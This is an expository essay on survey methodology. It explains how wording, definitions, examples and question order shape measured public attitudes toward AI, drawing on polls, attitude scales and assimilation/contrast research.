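# How examples, definitions and question order shape measured attitudes toward AI

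## What AI attitude surveys ask and where examples enter

Surveys of attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) record what people think and feel about a technology that most of them know mainly by name. Polling firms, newspapers, governments and academics run these surveys, and people cite the results in arguments about how to regulate AI and how AI models ought to behave. The term "AI" covers spam filters, chatbots, police cameras and hypothetical machines smarter than any human, and a pollster usually cannot tell which of these a respondent has in mind.

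People who answer the question "Is AI more good than bad?" may have different uses of AI in mind. Someone who used a chatbot that morning to rewrite a letter might answer "good", while someone who remembers a news item about police face recognition might answer "bad". Their answers count as a disagreement, even though the first person may dislike police face recognition as much as the second, and the second may use a chatbot every day. A police example won't necessarily make answers more negative, however. Even when a question names face recognition, answers can depend on who uses it and for what purpose. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) cites a US survey in which 59% of adults accepted police use of face recognition to spot security threats in public places, while 15% accepted its use by advertisers to track reactions to ads.

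Pollsters ask questions very close to this one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expect the reverse. Nobody knows how many of the 53% were thinking of a chatbot.

### The instruments

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Most of the questions are about AI in general, and the next largest group is about AI in a particular domain. Questions about knowledge and beliefs dominate. In surveys of the general public, only 4% of questions dealt with emotions and 7% with behaviour.

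The simplest instrument is a single poll question about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five such questions, all from US surveys in 2026, and finds more negative than positive answers to each. The size of the gap varied. In one survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In another, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, about four to three. Part of the difference comes from the first survey's middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose. Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent. When the second survey asked whether AI is good "for you personally", respondents split 50 to 49 in favour (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

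Psychologists prefer attitude scales, which combine a person's answers to several statements so that the quirks of any one statement matter less. Respondents to the AIAS-4 rate four statements from 1 to 10, including "I think AI technology is positive for humanity"; *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) prints all four. The ATTARI-12 has twelve statements, and its developers describe it on TU Chemnitz's *ATTARI* page as a measure of general views. It mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, so a person who agrees with everything scores near the middle, whereas the same person would score high on the AIAS-4 because all its statements are favourable.

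Researchers disagree about whether such generality is a fault. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) argues that two widely used scales, the ATAI and the GAAIS, use statements too general to capture views of one type of AI, such as programs that write text. But in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) found that scores on a ten-item version of the GAAIS predicted how comfortable people were with seven types of AI application, which suggests that its general statements do measure real attitudes.

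Other questions are about specific uses of AI. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) lists eight, and respondents judged whether AI helps more than it hurts in each. For finding products online, 49% chose "helps" and 15% chose "hurts". For keeping personal information private, 10% chose "helps" and 53% chose "hurts". The two answers were about level for police maintaining public safety, and 49% were not sure. "Helps" led for five of the eight uses, while 52% of respondents in the same survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. These results don't contradict each other, but reporting only one of them would give a very different impression from reporting only the other.

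A vignette is a short description of a situation. In the simplest design, described by Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski (2020) in *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation*, one random group reads a profile of a politician seeking re-election, and another reads the same profile plus an account of illicit activities. A study of AI could describe a clinic where software reads the scans, and vary whether a doctor checks the result. A vignette specifies an example more precisely than a name does, but readers can still interpret it differently. Diaz and colleagues point out that a reader in a rich district may see "corruption" as an inexcusable crime, while one in a poor district whose residents depend on their officeholder for help may see it as something like a good deed.

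Finally, in user studies, people try a system or read its output, then answer questions about it. The example is a real product doing a real task. A researcher who then writes about trust in "AI" is generalising from that product.

### Four steps to an answer

The standard account of how people answer survey questions helps explain how an example could change an answer. It has four steps: people understand the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement from them, and fit the judgement to the answer options. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) set it out for attitude questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, and developed it with Lance Rips in the book *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). According to the list of the book's sub-steps in Effortmark's *Book review*, understanding a question includes linking its key terms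 to the relevant concepts, and much can already go wrong there when the key term is "AI".

Tourangeau and Rasinski showed how earlier questions can affect answers about an unfamiliar issue, using the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 27.5% immediately after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because people took it for an anti-inflation measure. With another unfamiliar issue, clearer wording removed the effect. A definition of AI ought therefore to give some protection against the influence of earlier questions, but any examples in the definition may then influence answers in the same way.

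People answering a survey question recall only some of their relevant beliefs, and the easiest to recall are overrepresented. Respondents who had first answered questions on women's rights gave more support to legal abortion than those who had first answered questions on traditional values, and a group given neutral questions fell in between. Abortion was a familiar topic, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The researchers expected the effect only among people with mixed views, since committed partisans would recall the same beliefs without prompting. If that carries over to AI, earlier questions could shift many people's answers, since 36% of respondents in Pew's 2023 survey were equally concerned and excited.

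At the judgement step, people weigh what they have retrieved. An example can pull their judgement toward itself if they treat it as part of what they are judging (assimilation), or push their judgement away if they use it as a standard of comparison (contrast). An earlier question can also make a principle seem relevant. In one experiment, about half of Americans said they would let Communist newspaper reporters work in the United States, but nearly three quarters did when first asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters in, presumably because fairness then seemed relevant. Asking how often human drivers crash before asking about self-driving cars might have a similar effect.

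Respondents then have to pick from the options offered, and some adjust their choice to fit what they said earlier or what seems respectable. Someone who has just praised a chatbot may hesitate to tick "extremely bad" two questions later.

Real respondents are often hastier than this model implies. People with little interest in a topic may retrieve almost nothing and rely on cues in the immediate situation. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judges that the model still generates useful research but needs to be supplemented with an account of motivation (many respondents do just enough to get by) and one that treats the survey as a kind of conversation. The model is also better at explaining effects than at predicting them. Tourangeau and Rasinski acknowledge that context effects, which are differences in answers caused by what surrounds a question,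 are hard to predict and sometimes hard to replicate.

### Where examples enter

An example can reach the respondent through at least six parts of a survey or user study.

- The name for the technology. Dreksler and colleagues found surveys that used "algorithms", "robots", "automation" and "digital technologies" as well as "AI". "Robots" is close to being an example by itself.
- The definition. In 2023 Pew Research Center described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognizing speech or pictures". The German text of the ATTARI-12, which *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reproduces, mentions computers, online platforms and robots. It adds that in the extreme case AI lets machines perceive, act and learn independently, much as a human does. A reader of Pew's sentence might picture a phone that takes dictation. A reader of the German one might well picture something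 that walks.
- A list of uses. Pew split its eight uses between two random halves of the sample, so that one half considered car safety and health while the other considered privacy and the police. The general question about excitement and concern came before the list. Had it come after, the two halves would have approached it with different uses fresh in mind.
- Pictures. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment in which people rated slides, some of them showing violence, and the slides influenced later judgements of rape cases that seemed to have nothing to do with them. A humanoid robot on the opening page of an AI survey is worth some suspicion on those grounds.
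- Earlier questions, including ones that never mention AI.
- The system that participants try in a user study.

Researchers control all six, but not the exemplar, which is the instance a person has in mind while judging and may come from work, a film or the news. Diaz and colleagues describe a related problem called pretreatment, in which respondents may already have encountered, outside the survey, what the experimenter is about to show them. Quinnipiac University Poll published its September 2026 results after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and some respondents will have needed no prompting to think of those.

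### Split-ballot experiments and the margin of error

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments to find out whether a particular wording matters. As NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) explains, they randomly divide the sample into two halves and give each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, a difference in answers too large for chance must come from the difference between the versions. In Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, 60% of those asked about "jobs" thought plenty were available locally, compared with 48% of those asked about "good jobs". The same method can test the order of questions, or whether mentioning a robot in a definition changes the answers.

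The margin of error in a poll report does not cover the effects of question wording. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 3 percentage points either way when n = 1,000. A sample of a million would shrink the margin to about 0.1 points but would not reduce the wording effect. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the margin also applies only to probability samples, which are drawn by chance from the population. By Dreksler and colleagues' count, only 18% of AI surveys use them.

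If a split ballot divides 1,000 respondents into two groups of 500, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between them. An experiment of that size could easily miss a 4-point wording effect, so finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence that wording is harmless. With Pew's halves of roughly 5,600, the margin falls to about 2 points, before adjusting for weighting.

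Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, argues that a poll's reported margin of error is usually too small because it covers only sampling error. She cites a review of 2020 US election polls in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin, and a proposal by other researchers to double that margin. Election polls can be checked against the vote count, but there is no such check for AI survey answers like "more good than bad".

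### Two meanings of "bias"

Because that count is missing, the word "bias" is ambiguous here. In its first meaning, bias is a departure from the truth. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, start with a question about last year's income. A true answer exists, even if it is hard to establish, but people get it wrong because they forget dividends or don't mention gambling. The observed response is the true response plus the average of all such response effects. Using the word this way about AI attitudes assumes that each person has a true attitude that a better question would uncover. Diaz and colleagues put "true" attitudes in quotation marks because researchers keep revising their ideas of what these are.

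In its second meaning, bias is only a difference between two defensible questions. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". The experiment cannot show which figure is biased. Similarly, if one definition of AI mentions speech recognition and another mentions robots, a critic who calls one of them slanted would need an agreed list of what AI consists of and how much weight each item carries, and no such list exists.

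An answer that seems distorted by an earlier question may sometimes be better considered than the one people would otherwise have given. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that an earlier question can change people's minds lastingly when it leads them to apply a norm they had not noticed was relevant.

Which meaning fits AI surveys depends on what people already think when they are asked, and there are three main views about that. One is that people mostly have no ready answer and build one from the examples that come to mind. Another is that they hold a fairly stable overall attitude toward AI, which still shows in their answers when the wording changes. The third is that people judge particular uses of AI and hardly have an opinion about "AI as a whole" until a pollster asks for one.

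## The view that answers are built from the examples that come to mind

On this view, someone's answer to "Is AI more good than bad?" can change from one month to the next because different uses of AI come to mind, even if their opinion of each use stays the same.

In *Attitude Construction* (2007), the social psychologist Norbert Schwarz makes a strong case for this view. He reasons that people judge things in order to decide what to do, so a judgement should give extra weight to recent experience, similar situations and the person's current goals. Researchers deplore the resulting changes in people's answers because they want to predict what people will think and do later, which the people answering have no need to do.

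### Reasons to doubt that people store opinions

Implicit measures, which record reactions too quick for deliberation, also give results that depend on context. Psychologists had hoped these measures would reveal a stored attitude beneath the changing answers. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, the same Black faces drew more negative automatic reactions against an urban street scene than against a church scene. People also react automatically to objects they have never seen before and so cannot have a stored opinion of.

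A review by Krosnick and Abelson, which Schwarz quotes, rejected the hypothesis that context effects are greater for weak attitudes, even though strong attitudes do resist persuasion. Schwarz's explanation is that people are on guard against arguments but not against questions, and that a thought brought to mind by a survey question feels like their own. If that is right, a respondent who is sure that AI is dangerous may be as easy to influence with an example as someone who has hardly thought about AI. Tourangeau and Rasinski, by contrast, expected only people with mixed views to be open to such influence.

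Schwarz argues that answers can stay stable even when people build them afresh each time, so stability doesn't show that they have stored opinions. The same examples may come to mind both times, because the questionnaire hasn't changed or because the person thinks of those examples all the time. Or the person may think of different examples but like them about as much. Schwarz cites 1997 work by Sia, Lord and colleagues to support the point that replacing one piece of information with another of similar value doesn't change the judgement. A respondent who thought of a translation app in March and a spam filter in June could give AI the same score in both months. Steady results in a tracking poll are therefore weak evidence that people have firm opinions.

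Some judgements that psychologists had assumed to be fixed also change over time. Garcia-Marques, Santos and Mackie (2006), in *Stereotypes*, followed the same people over a few weeks and measured which traits they ascribed to a group, which members they thought typical and which members came to mind. Across four studies with 267 participants, the stability of these judgements was only low to moderate.

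### What people might store instead

Theories differ about what people store in memory. In the exemplar model of social judgement that Eliot Smith and Michael Zárate published in 1992, people store particular cases. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a model of this kind, in which people store cases as they interpreted them at the time. Whatever they now have to judge brings the most similar cases to mind, and similarity depends on which features they are paying attention to. Someone who notices the word "intelligence" in a question about AI might recall a chess computer, while someone worried about work might recall a warehouse robot.

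In Charles Lord and Mark Lepper's attitude representation theory, from 1999, an attitude is a set of possible evaluative responses, and the context influences which of them a person gives. Lord explains in *Houses Built on Sand* that people combine what they assume about an object with what they perceive in the immediate situation. The theory helps to explain why opinions are often a poor guide to behaviour. Schwarz describes a study by Ramsey, Lord and colleagues in which people evaluated former substance abusers as a category and later had to respond to one of them. Their evaluations predicted their behaviour better when the person's description matched the picture of the category they had given two weeks earlier. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is untrustworthy and then asks a chatbot for medical advice may be doing something similar, if the word "AI" doesn't bring chatbots to mind.

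In political science, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever are uppermost in their minds at the moment. In Tourangeau's related theory, people sample from their stored beliefs, and he calls the whole stock of beliefs the attitude. Schwarz's account does not rely on such a stock. He accepts that people sometimes remember an earlier judgement and use it in a new one, but he sees no need for a separate thing called an attitude.

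Under all of these theories, an example can change an answer, but the direction of the change is less clear. Reading about an autonomous weapon could make someone think worse of AI, or it could make the AI they know look harmless by comparison.

### The inclusion/exclusion model

Schwarz and Herbert Bless developed a model to explain when each of these happens. It goes back to *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1991). *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* (Bless and Schwarz, 2010) reviews almost two decades of research on it.

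According to the model, a person who evaluates something forms two mental representations on the spot, one of the thing being judged (the target) and one of a standard to compare it with. For a question about AI, the standard might be other technologies or life before AI. People build both representations from whatever comes to mind most easily, and they stop searching once they feel sure enough to answer.

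An example pulls a judgement toward itself when people include it in their idea of the thing being judged (assimilation), and pushes the judgement away when they include it in the standard they compare that thing with (contrast).

Where an example goes depends on three questions that people settle without noticing. Bless and Schwarz call them filters.

- Why did this come to mind? People usually take a thought to be their own reaction to the thing they are judging. If they suspect that something irrelevant put it there, they leave it out. They rarely suspect an earlier survey question, because they assume that neighbouring questions belong together.
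- Does it describe the target? People include an example that seems typical of the category, and exclude one that seems odd or belongs to another category. Most of the factors that researchers have studied work through this filter.
- Is it appropriate to use it here? People avoid telling someone the same thing twice. A respondent who has just described their marriage may take a question about life "in general" to be about everything else.

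People include an example only if it passes all three filters. An example that fails one may become part of the standard if it bears on the judgement. In a study by Schwarz and colleagues, German participants first estimated either how often Germans drink beer or vodka, or how many calories the drink contains. They then rated wine, coffee and milk on how typically German they were. The first drink produced contrast only when participants had estimated how often Germans drink it, presumably because calories have nothing to do with being German. By the same logic, a question about how much electricity a military drone uses might do little to change what people think of AI's morals.

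In the model, an extreme example has more influence than a mild one, and three bad examples have more than one. But each example has less influence as more examples come to mind, whether in the target or in the standard.

Contrast can also arise without a new standard. If people normally include something good in a category and a question leads them to leave it out, the category looks worse. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, call this subtraction and expect it to be rare. Subtraction affects only that category, whereas a new standard affects everything people compare with it.

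### Politicians in general and politicians by name

The best-known test used a West German scandal, the Barschel affair. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, asked 32 students at the University of Mannheim to rate the trustworthiness of politicians from 1 to 11. They chose students without a party preference because the culprits all came from one party. Before giving their ratings, half of the students wrote down the names of politicians involved in the scandal.

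Among students who began by rating politicians in general, recalling the scandal lowered the average from 5.0 to 3.4. Among students who began by rating three named politicians who had no part in the affair, recalling it raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6. According to the model, students included the disgraced politician when they judged politicians in general. They couldn't include him in a judgment of another individual, so they used him as a standard of comparison, which made the others look more honest.

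The evidence for contrast is weak. Each average comes from eight students, and the rise of 0.7 points was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p < .08). The evidence that the scandal affected the two kinds of judgement differently is much stronger (p < .008).

All the students then made the other judgement, and the results reversed. Students who had started with the named politicians rated politicians in general at 5.5 if they had recalled the scandal and 4.1 if they had not. They seem to have based their second answer on their first. A researcher who looked only at these second answers would have concluded that scandals increase trust in politicians.

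Bless, Igou and colleagues replicated both original effects in *Reducing context effects by adding context information* (2000). Thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in specific ones. Both effects became smaller when participants thought of additional politicians, as the model predicts.

### Changing only the category

The results of the scandal experiment could have other explanations, because a question about "politicians in general" differs from a question about a named person in more than one way. A cleaner test keeps the example and the target the same and changes only how people categorise the example.

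*Context effects in political judgement* (Bless and Schwarz, 1998) reports two experiments, with 146 and 32 German students, on how thinking about Richard von Weizsäcker affected opinions of his party. Von Weizsäcker was the highly respected president of West Germany and then of the united country. He was a career party politician, but the presidency is supposed to stand above party politics. Some students were asked which party he had belonged to for more than 20 years, and others were asked which office set him apart from party politics. Those asked about his party then rated it more favourably than those asked about his office.

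Diederik Stapel and Schwarz published a similar experiment in the same year about Colin Powell, a popular American general who had joined the Republican Party but declined to run as its presidential candidate. Participants thought more highly of the party after being asked which party he had joined than after being asked which party he did not want to run for. According to the anonymous notes in Wikisum's *Stapel and Schwarz*, the media could therefore affect the party's standing by choosing which of Powell's two decisions to emphasise. Investigators later found that Stapel had fabricated data in many papers, so his Powell experiment deserves little weight. The von Weizsäcker experiments, which did not involve Stapel, support the same point.

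Small changes in wording can change the direction of an example's effect. Bless and Michaela Wänke asked people to pick two television programmes from a list, either two that were "typically favorable" or two that were "atypically favorable". Both groups picked the same two, because all the programmes on the list were about equally typical. But those who had called their picks typical then rated television programmes in general more favourably than those who had called them atypical. In another study, new university students recalled a good or bad event from the last two years. Recalling a good event made them more satisfied with their current lives, but it made them less satisfied when the instructions added "that is, before you came to the university".

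A survey writer could easily do the same with AI by accident. "AI systems such as autonomous weapons" presents the weapons as typical, while "Apart from special cases such as autonomous weapons, AI systems..." presents them as exceptions. Both versions make people think of weapons, but under the model they could move answers in opposite directions.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a respondent rates four uses of AI from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), and her opinion of AI is the average of the uses she has in mind. She gives spam filters 9, software that reads medical scans 8, chatbots 7 and police cameras 4. With all four in mind, she gives AI 7. She gives it 8.5 if she thinks only of spam filters and the scan software, and 5.5 if she thinks only of chatbots and police cameras, even though her opinion of each use stays the same.

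Now a question mentions an autonomous weapon, which she rates at 2. If she counts it as AI, her average falls to (9 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 2) / 5 = 6. In general, if she has n uses in mind with an average rating of m, adding a use that she rates at w changes her answer by (w − m) / (n + 1). The weapon lowers her answer by one point when she has four uses in mind. It would lower her answer by 2.5 points if she had been thinking only of chatbots, and by half a point if she had nine uses in mind with the same average of 7.

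She might instead think of the weapon as a different kind of thing and compare AI with it. The model has no formula for this, so suppose that her answer is 5 plus the difference between AI's average and her standard. Her usual standard is the average rating of four other technologies, which is 5, so her answer is 7. Adding the weapon, which she rates 2, lowers the standard to (20 + 2) / 5 = 4.4 and raises her answer to 7.6.

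| What she does with the weapon | Average for AI | Standard | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think of it | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Counts it as AI | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Compares AI with it | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Removing an example works differently from adding one. If she always counts weapons as AI, her usual answer is 6, and a definition that limits "AI" to civilian uses raises it to 7.

In this example, a survey could also miss a large effect. If half of the sample counted the weapon as AI and the other half compared AI with it, the average answer would be 6.8. That is close to 7, so a pollster might conclude that mentioning weapons makes no difference, although it changed everyone's answer. Bless and Schwarz acknowledge a related gap in their own evidence, which consists mostly of group averages. This makes it hard to tell whether opposing effects occur within one person or in different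 people.

### What the model predicts for AI surveys

The experiments above are about politicians, parties, drinks, television programmes and students' lives, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. It still gives some fairly definite predictions.

A bad example should usually lower ratings of AI in general, an effect called assimilation, unless the wording marks the example as an exception. Bless and Schwarz contrast loose categories, such as "things in a house", with uniform ones, such as "birds". People can include a wider range of things in a loose category, and AI seems closer to that kind, so they are more likely to treat the bad example as part of AI.

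The same bad example should raise ratings of a specific AI system that respondents know well. Bless and Schwarz use this mechanism to explain why Americans distrust Congress but trust their own representative. Corrupt politicians count as part of Congress, but they also make one's own representative look good by comparison. The same mechanism might contribute to a similar gap in the ABC News poll, where respondents rated AI worse for society than for themselves. But there are simpler explanations. For example, a person may benefit from a chatbot and sincerely believe that chatbots are bad for other people.

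Bad news about AI should lower trust in an unfamiliar system as well as in AI in general. People who know little about a particular politician judge that person by what they think of politicians, so Bless and Schwarz expect one politician's scandal to hurt little-known colleagues while helping better-known ones. Similarly, news of a rogue AI agent would lower trust in an unknown company's chatbot and might raise trust in a familiar one.

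Each example should matter less in a definition that lists many. Examples should also matter less as people learn more about AI. Simmons, Bickart and Lynch found that earlier questions influenced political judgements less as an election approached, presumably because voters by then had more information in mind. Chatbots are now part of daily life for many people, so an experiment that changed answers about AI in 2018 might have a weaker effect if repeated today.

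The model predicts that the same example can shift opinions of AI in general and of a named system in opposite directions, and this is the prediction that most needs a test. A survey could mention an autonomous weapon to a random half of respondents, then ask half of each group about AI in general and half about a chatbot they use. If the model is right, mentioning the weapon should lower ratings of AI in general and raise ratings of the chatbot. An experiment that measures only opinions of "AI" can show that an example matters, but it can't distinguish this model from the simpler theory that bad examples put people in a bad mood about everything.

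### Can the model predict the direction?

The main objection is that the model can be used to explain any result afterwards. If a frightening example makes people more negative about AI, researchers can conclude that they included it, or that they excluded it if they become more positive. The model is therefore of little use to someone writing a questionnaire who wants to know what effect an example will have.

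Many things can affect whether the result is assimilation or contrast. Bless and Schwarz list the person's mood, how much attention they are paying, the names of products and even a box drawn around two questions. Culture can matter too. Haberstroh and colleagues asked students about their studies and about life in general. Asking about studies first strengthened the correlation between the two answers among German students (from .53 to .78) but weakened it among Chinese students (from .50 to .36). An international AI survey that uses the same question order everywhere might therefore produce assimilation in one country and contrast in another.

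Schwarz and Bless reply that the processes are simple, even though many things influence them. Anything that leads people to include an example produces assimilation, and anything that leads them to exclude it can produce contrast. The experiments with von Weizsäcker and with the television programmes support this reply, because the researchers controlled the categorisation and predicted the direction in advance. Researchers can also make predictions before collecting data from the difference between a group and its individual members, and from the difference between subtraction and a changed standard. They can check the second difference by seeing whether judgements of other targets change as well.

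This answers the charge that the model is empty, but it helps less with an ordinary poll, because a pollster who adds one example to a definition of AI has not controlled how people will categorise that example. Bless and Schwarz concede that one factor can affect several filters, that researchers can't always tell which filter was responsible, and that the model may need more filters in future. Researchers can measure how people categorise an example by asking a separate sample whether, say, an autonomous weapon is a typical case of AI. They can then use the answers to predict the direction of the effect before running the experiment.

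### Replications and failures

Bless and Schwarz say that the model's core predictions "have fared well in empirical tests". But much of the evidence they cite comes from their own work and that of a small group of collaborators, and some of the experiments were tiny. They also rely on Stapel's work at several points, including for the claim that prompting people to think about "comparison" or "interpretation" can turn assimilation into contrast or the reverse. That claim now needs independent support.

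Evidence from a real scandal is mixed. von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020), in *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, surveyed the same voters before and just after a major scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among supporters of the candidate who knew a lot about the scandal, trust in other politicians fell. The model predicts this fall, an assimilation effect, if those voters took "other politicians" to mean politicians as a group, but it predicts the opposite if they were thinking of particular people.

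Large replication projects have failed to reproduce some related findings. Many Labs 2, a multi-laboratory project published in 2018, repeated a study by Schwarz and colleagues in which people's answers about life as a whole followed their answers about a relationship more closely when the relationship question came first. It found no such increase. Another joint replication from that year found almost no effect in a classic priming experiment, in which reading about hostile behaviour was expected to make people see a stranger as hostile. Bless and Schwarz draw mainly on priming experiments for their first filter, about why a thought came to mind, so that part of their model now has the weakest support. The idea that people include typical examples and exclude odd ones rests on different experiments.

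Even perfect replications would not prove that people lack stored opinions about AI, and Schwarz acknowledges that no critical experiment can decide the matter. Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, who defend stored attitudes, accept that context influences every answer but argue that the answers vary around a stable average. Schwarz prefers his own view because it needs fewer assumptions. If general principles of judgement explain both the changes and the stability, there is no need to assume an underlying attitude as well. This argument holds only if the principles do explain the stability. If a person's answers about AI stay similar even when the questionnaire's examples differ sharply in how favourable they are, a stable attitude becomes the simpler explanation.

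## The view that people hold a stable general attitude toward AI

People who say AI will make the world worse usually also say that it frightens them and that they would rather avoid it. They give much the same answers a month later. Opinion also keeps leaning the same way when American pollsters word the question differently. A simple explanation is that each person has a general attitude toward AI, an overall evaluation of it.

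People who hold this view can accept that wording shifts answers up or down overall. They argue that surveys can still show who is more favourable than whom, whether opinion is improving, and what sort of person dislikes AI, just as bathroom scales that read two kilos too heavy still show whether someone has gained weight.

### Attitude, shift and error

The view amounts to a small model of measurement:

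answer = attitude + shift due to the question + error

The shift is the effect of the wording, the definition or the items before the question. The error comes from haphazard influences, such as misreading a word. Errors raise answers about as often as they lower them, so they mostly cancel out in the average of a large sample. The shift doesn't cancel out if it moves most people's answers in the same direction.

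The harm done by a question's effect on answers depends on whether the effect is the same for everyone. In an invented example with no measurement error, four respondents rate AI from 0 to 10. One question lowers everyone's answer by 1. Another mentions police cameras, which lowers the answers of the two respondents who distrust the police by 2 and doesn't affect the other two.

| | Trusts the police | Attitude | Answer, equal shift | Answer, unequal shift |
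|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | No | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Respondent B | No | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Respondent C | Yes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Respondent D | Yes | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap between trusting and distrusting | | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Correlation with trust in the police | | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Both questions give an average of 5 instead of 6. The equal shift causes no other error. Subtracting the same number from everybody leaves each person's distance from the average unchanged, so group differences and correlations stay the same. Trends also stay the same. If all four attitudes rise by half a point, the average answer rises from 5 to 5.5.

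With the unequal shift, a researcher would find that people who trust the police are 2 points more favourable toward AI, and might propose a theory to explain the difference, even though the two groups have identical attitudes toward AI. The researcher could also find a false trend. If C stops trusting the police during the year, C's answer falls from 4 to 2 and the average falls from 5 to 4.5, although nobody's attitude toward AI has changed.

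Even a question that shifts everyone's answers equally can change the gap between groups when pollsters report percentages. Suppose attitudes in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the second group is half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) more favourable. If everyone above the first group's average answers "good", 50% of the first group and 69% of the second will do so. If a harsher question moves everyone down by 1.5 standard deviations, those figures fall to 7% and 16%, and the second group's lead shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9.

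### Scales for a general attitude

Psychologists who accept this view rely on attitude scales. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, designed the ATTARI-12 to cover beliefs ("AI offers solutions to many world problems"), feelings ("I am afraid of AI") and intentions ("I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI"). When 490 Americans from an online work platform completed it, the distinction between these three kinds of statement explained little about their answers, and much less than the distinction between favourable and unfavourable statements. A single general factor accounted for 79% of the variation that the statements had in common, and a factor specific to the unfavourable statements accounted for the other 21%.

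Researchers disagree about whether favourable and unfavourable statements measure the same thing. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) gave 304 British adults 12 favourable statements and 8 unfavourable ones, and scored both sets so that a high number always meant a favourable view. The two sets correlated at only about 0.40, and they advise against combining them into one score. Many people apparently find AI both exciting and sinister. Stein and colleagues suggest that such pairs of subscales cover opposite ends of one spectrum, but in that case the correlation should be much higher. A habit of agreeing with statements could explain part of the shortfall, because it raises the score on the favourable set and lowers the score on the unfavourable set.

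In *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) started with five statements, including "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". He dropped that one because answers to it correlated weakly with answers to the rest (between 0.15 and 0.34). The remaining four are more consistent with each other, but the scale lost its only statement about danger. Someone who uses AI happily at work and expects it to end badly for humanity can get a high score.

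The ATAI has five statements about AI, which *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* lists in full. Two are about acceptance, including "I trust artificial intelligence", and three are about fear, including "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind".

Most of these scales also give examples before the first statement. Grassini's participants read about virtual assistants, streaming recommendations, grammar checkers and chatbots, all fairly harmless. GAAIS respondents read about computers, robots and other devices, possibly with sensors or cameras, and later rate the claim that AI "is used to spy on people". The ATTARI-12's text ends by mentioning robots. Stein and colleagues call that text an integral part of the measurement, which is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their aim of measuring attitudes independently of any context. Gnambs et al. (2025), some of whom worked on the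 ATTARI-12, have since developed a separate scale for AI in work, health and education.

### What the scores predict

Scores on the ATTARI-12 correlate with attitudes toward voice assistants (0.60) and robots (0.68), but hardly at all with a wish to make a good impression (0.04). German students with higher scores were more interested in careers involving AI. In another American sample, agreeable people scored higher, and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories scored lower. The link with agreeableness supports the idea of a general attitude, because there is no obvious reason why agreeable people would think of nicer examples of AI. The support is modest, since age, gender and nine personality measures together explained only 14% of the differences in scores.

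The GAAIS has similar support. People who distrusted corporations tended to score lower on both sets of statements. In an earlier sample of 100 people, those who scored higher on either set also tended to be more comfortable with particular uses of AI, from detecting life on other planets to psychotherapy for phobias.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of questionnaire answers predicting other questionnaire answers, often given within the same few minutes. It is less clear whether the scales predict what people do. Grassini leaves it to future research to test whether the AIAS-4 predicts actual use of AI.

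There is less evidence on stability over time. Stein and colleagues gave the German ATTARI-12 twice to 150 students, about 31 days apart. Their scores correlated at 0.80, and the average barely changed (3.51, then 3.49 on a five-point scale). Even if no attitude had changed, random error would have limited the correlation to about 0.9, so most students kept roughly the same rank. But a month is short, and the students read the same definition of AI both times.

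The number of scales keeps growing. In *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, Olpak (2026) searched a large database of journal articles and found 298 studies since 2022 that developed or tested a scale about AI. Attitude was the most common subject, with 51 studies. The scales divide attitude into one to six parts. Even scales with the same number of parts may have little in common. One separates positive from negative attitudes, while another separates effects on operations and the workforce from clinical benefits. Two studies of "attitudes toward AI" can therefore disagree because they measured different things.

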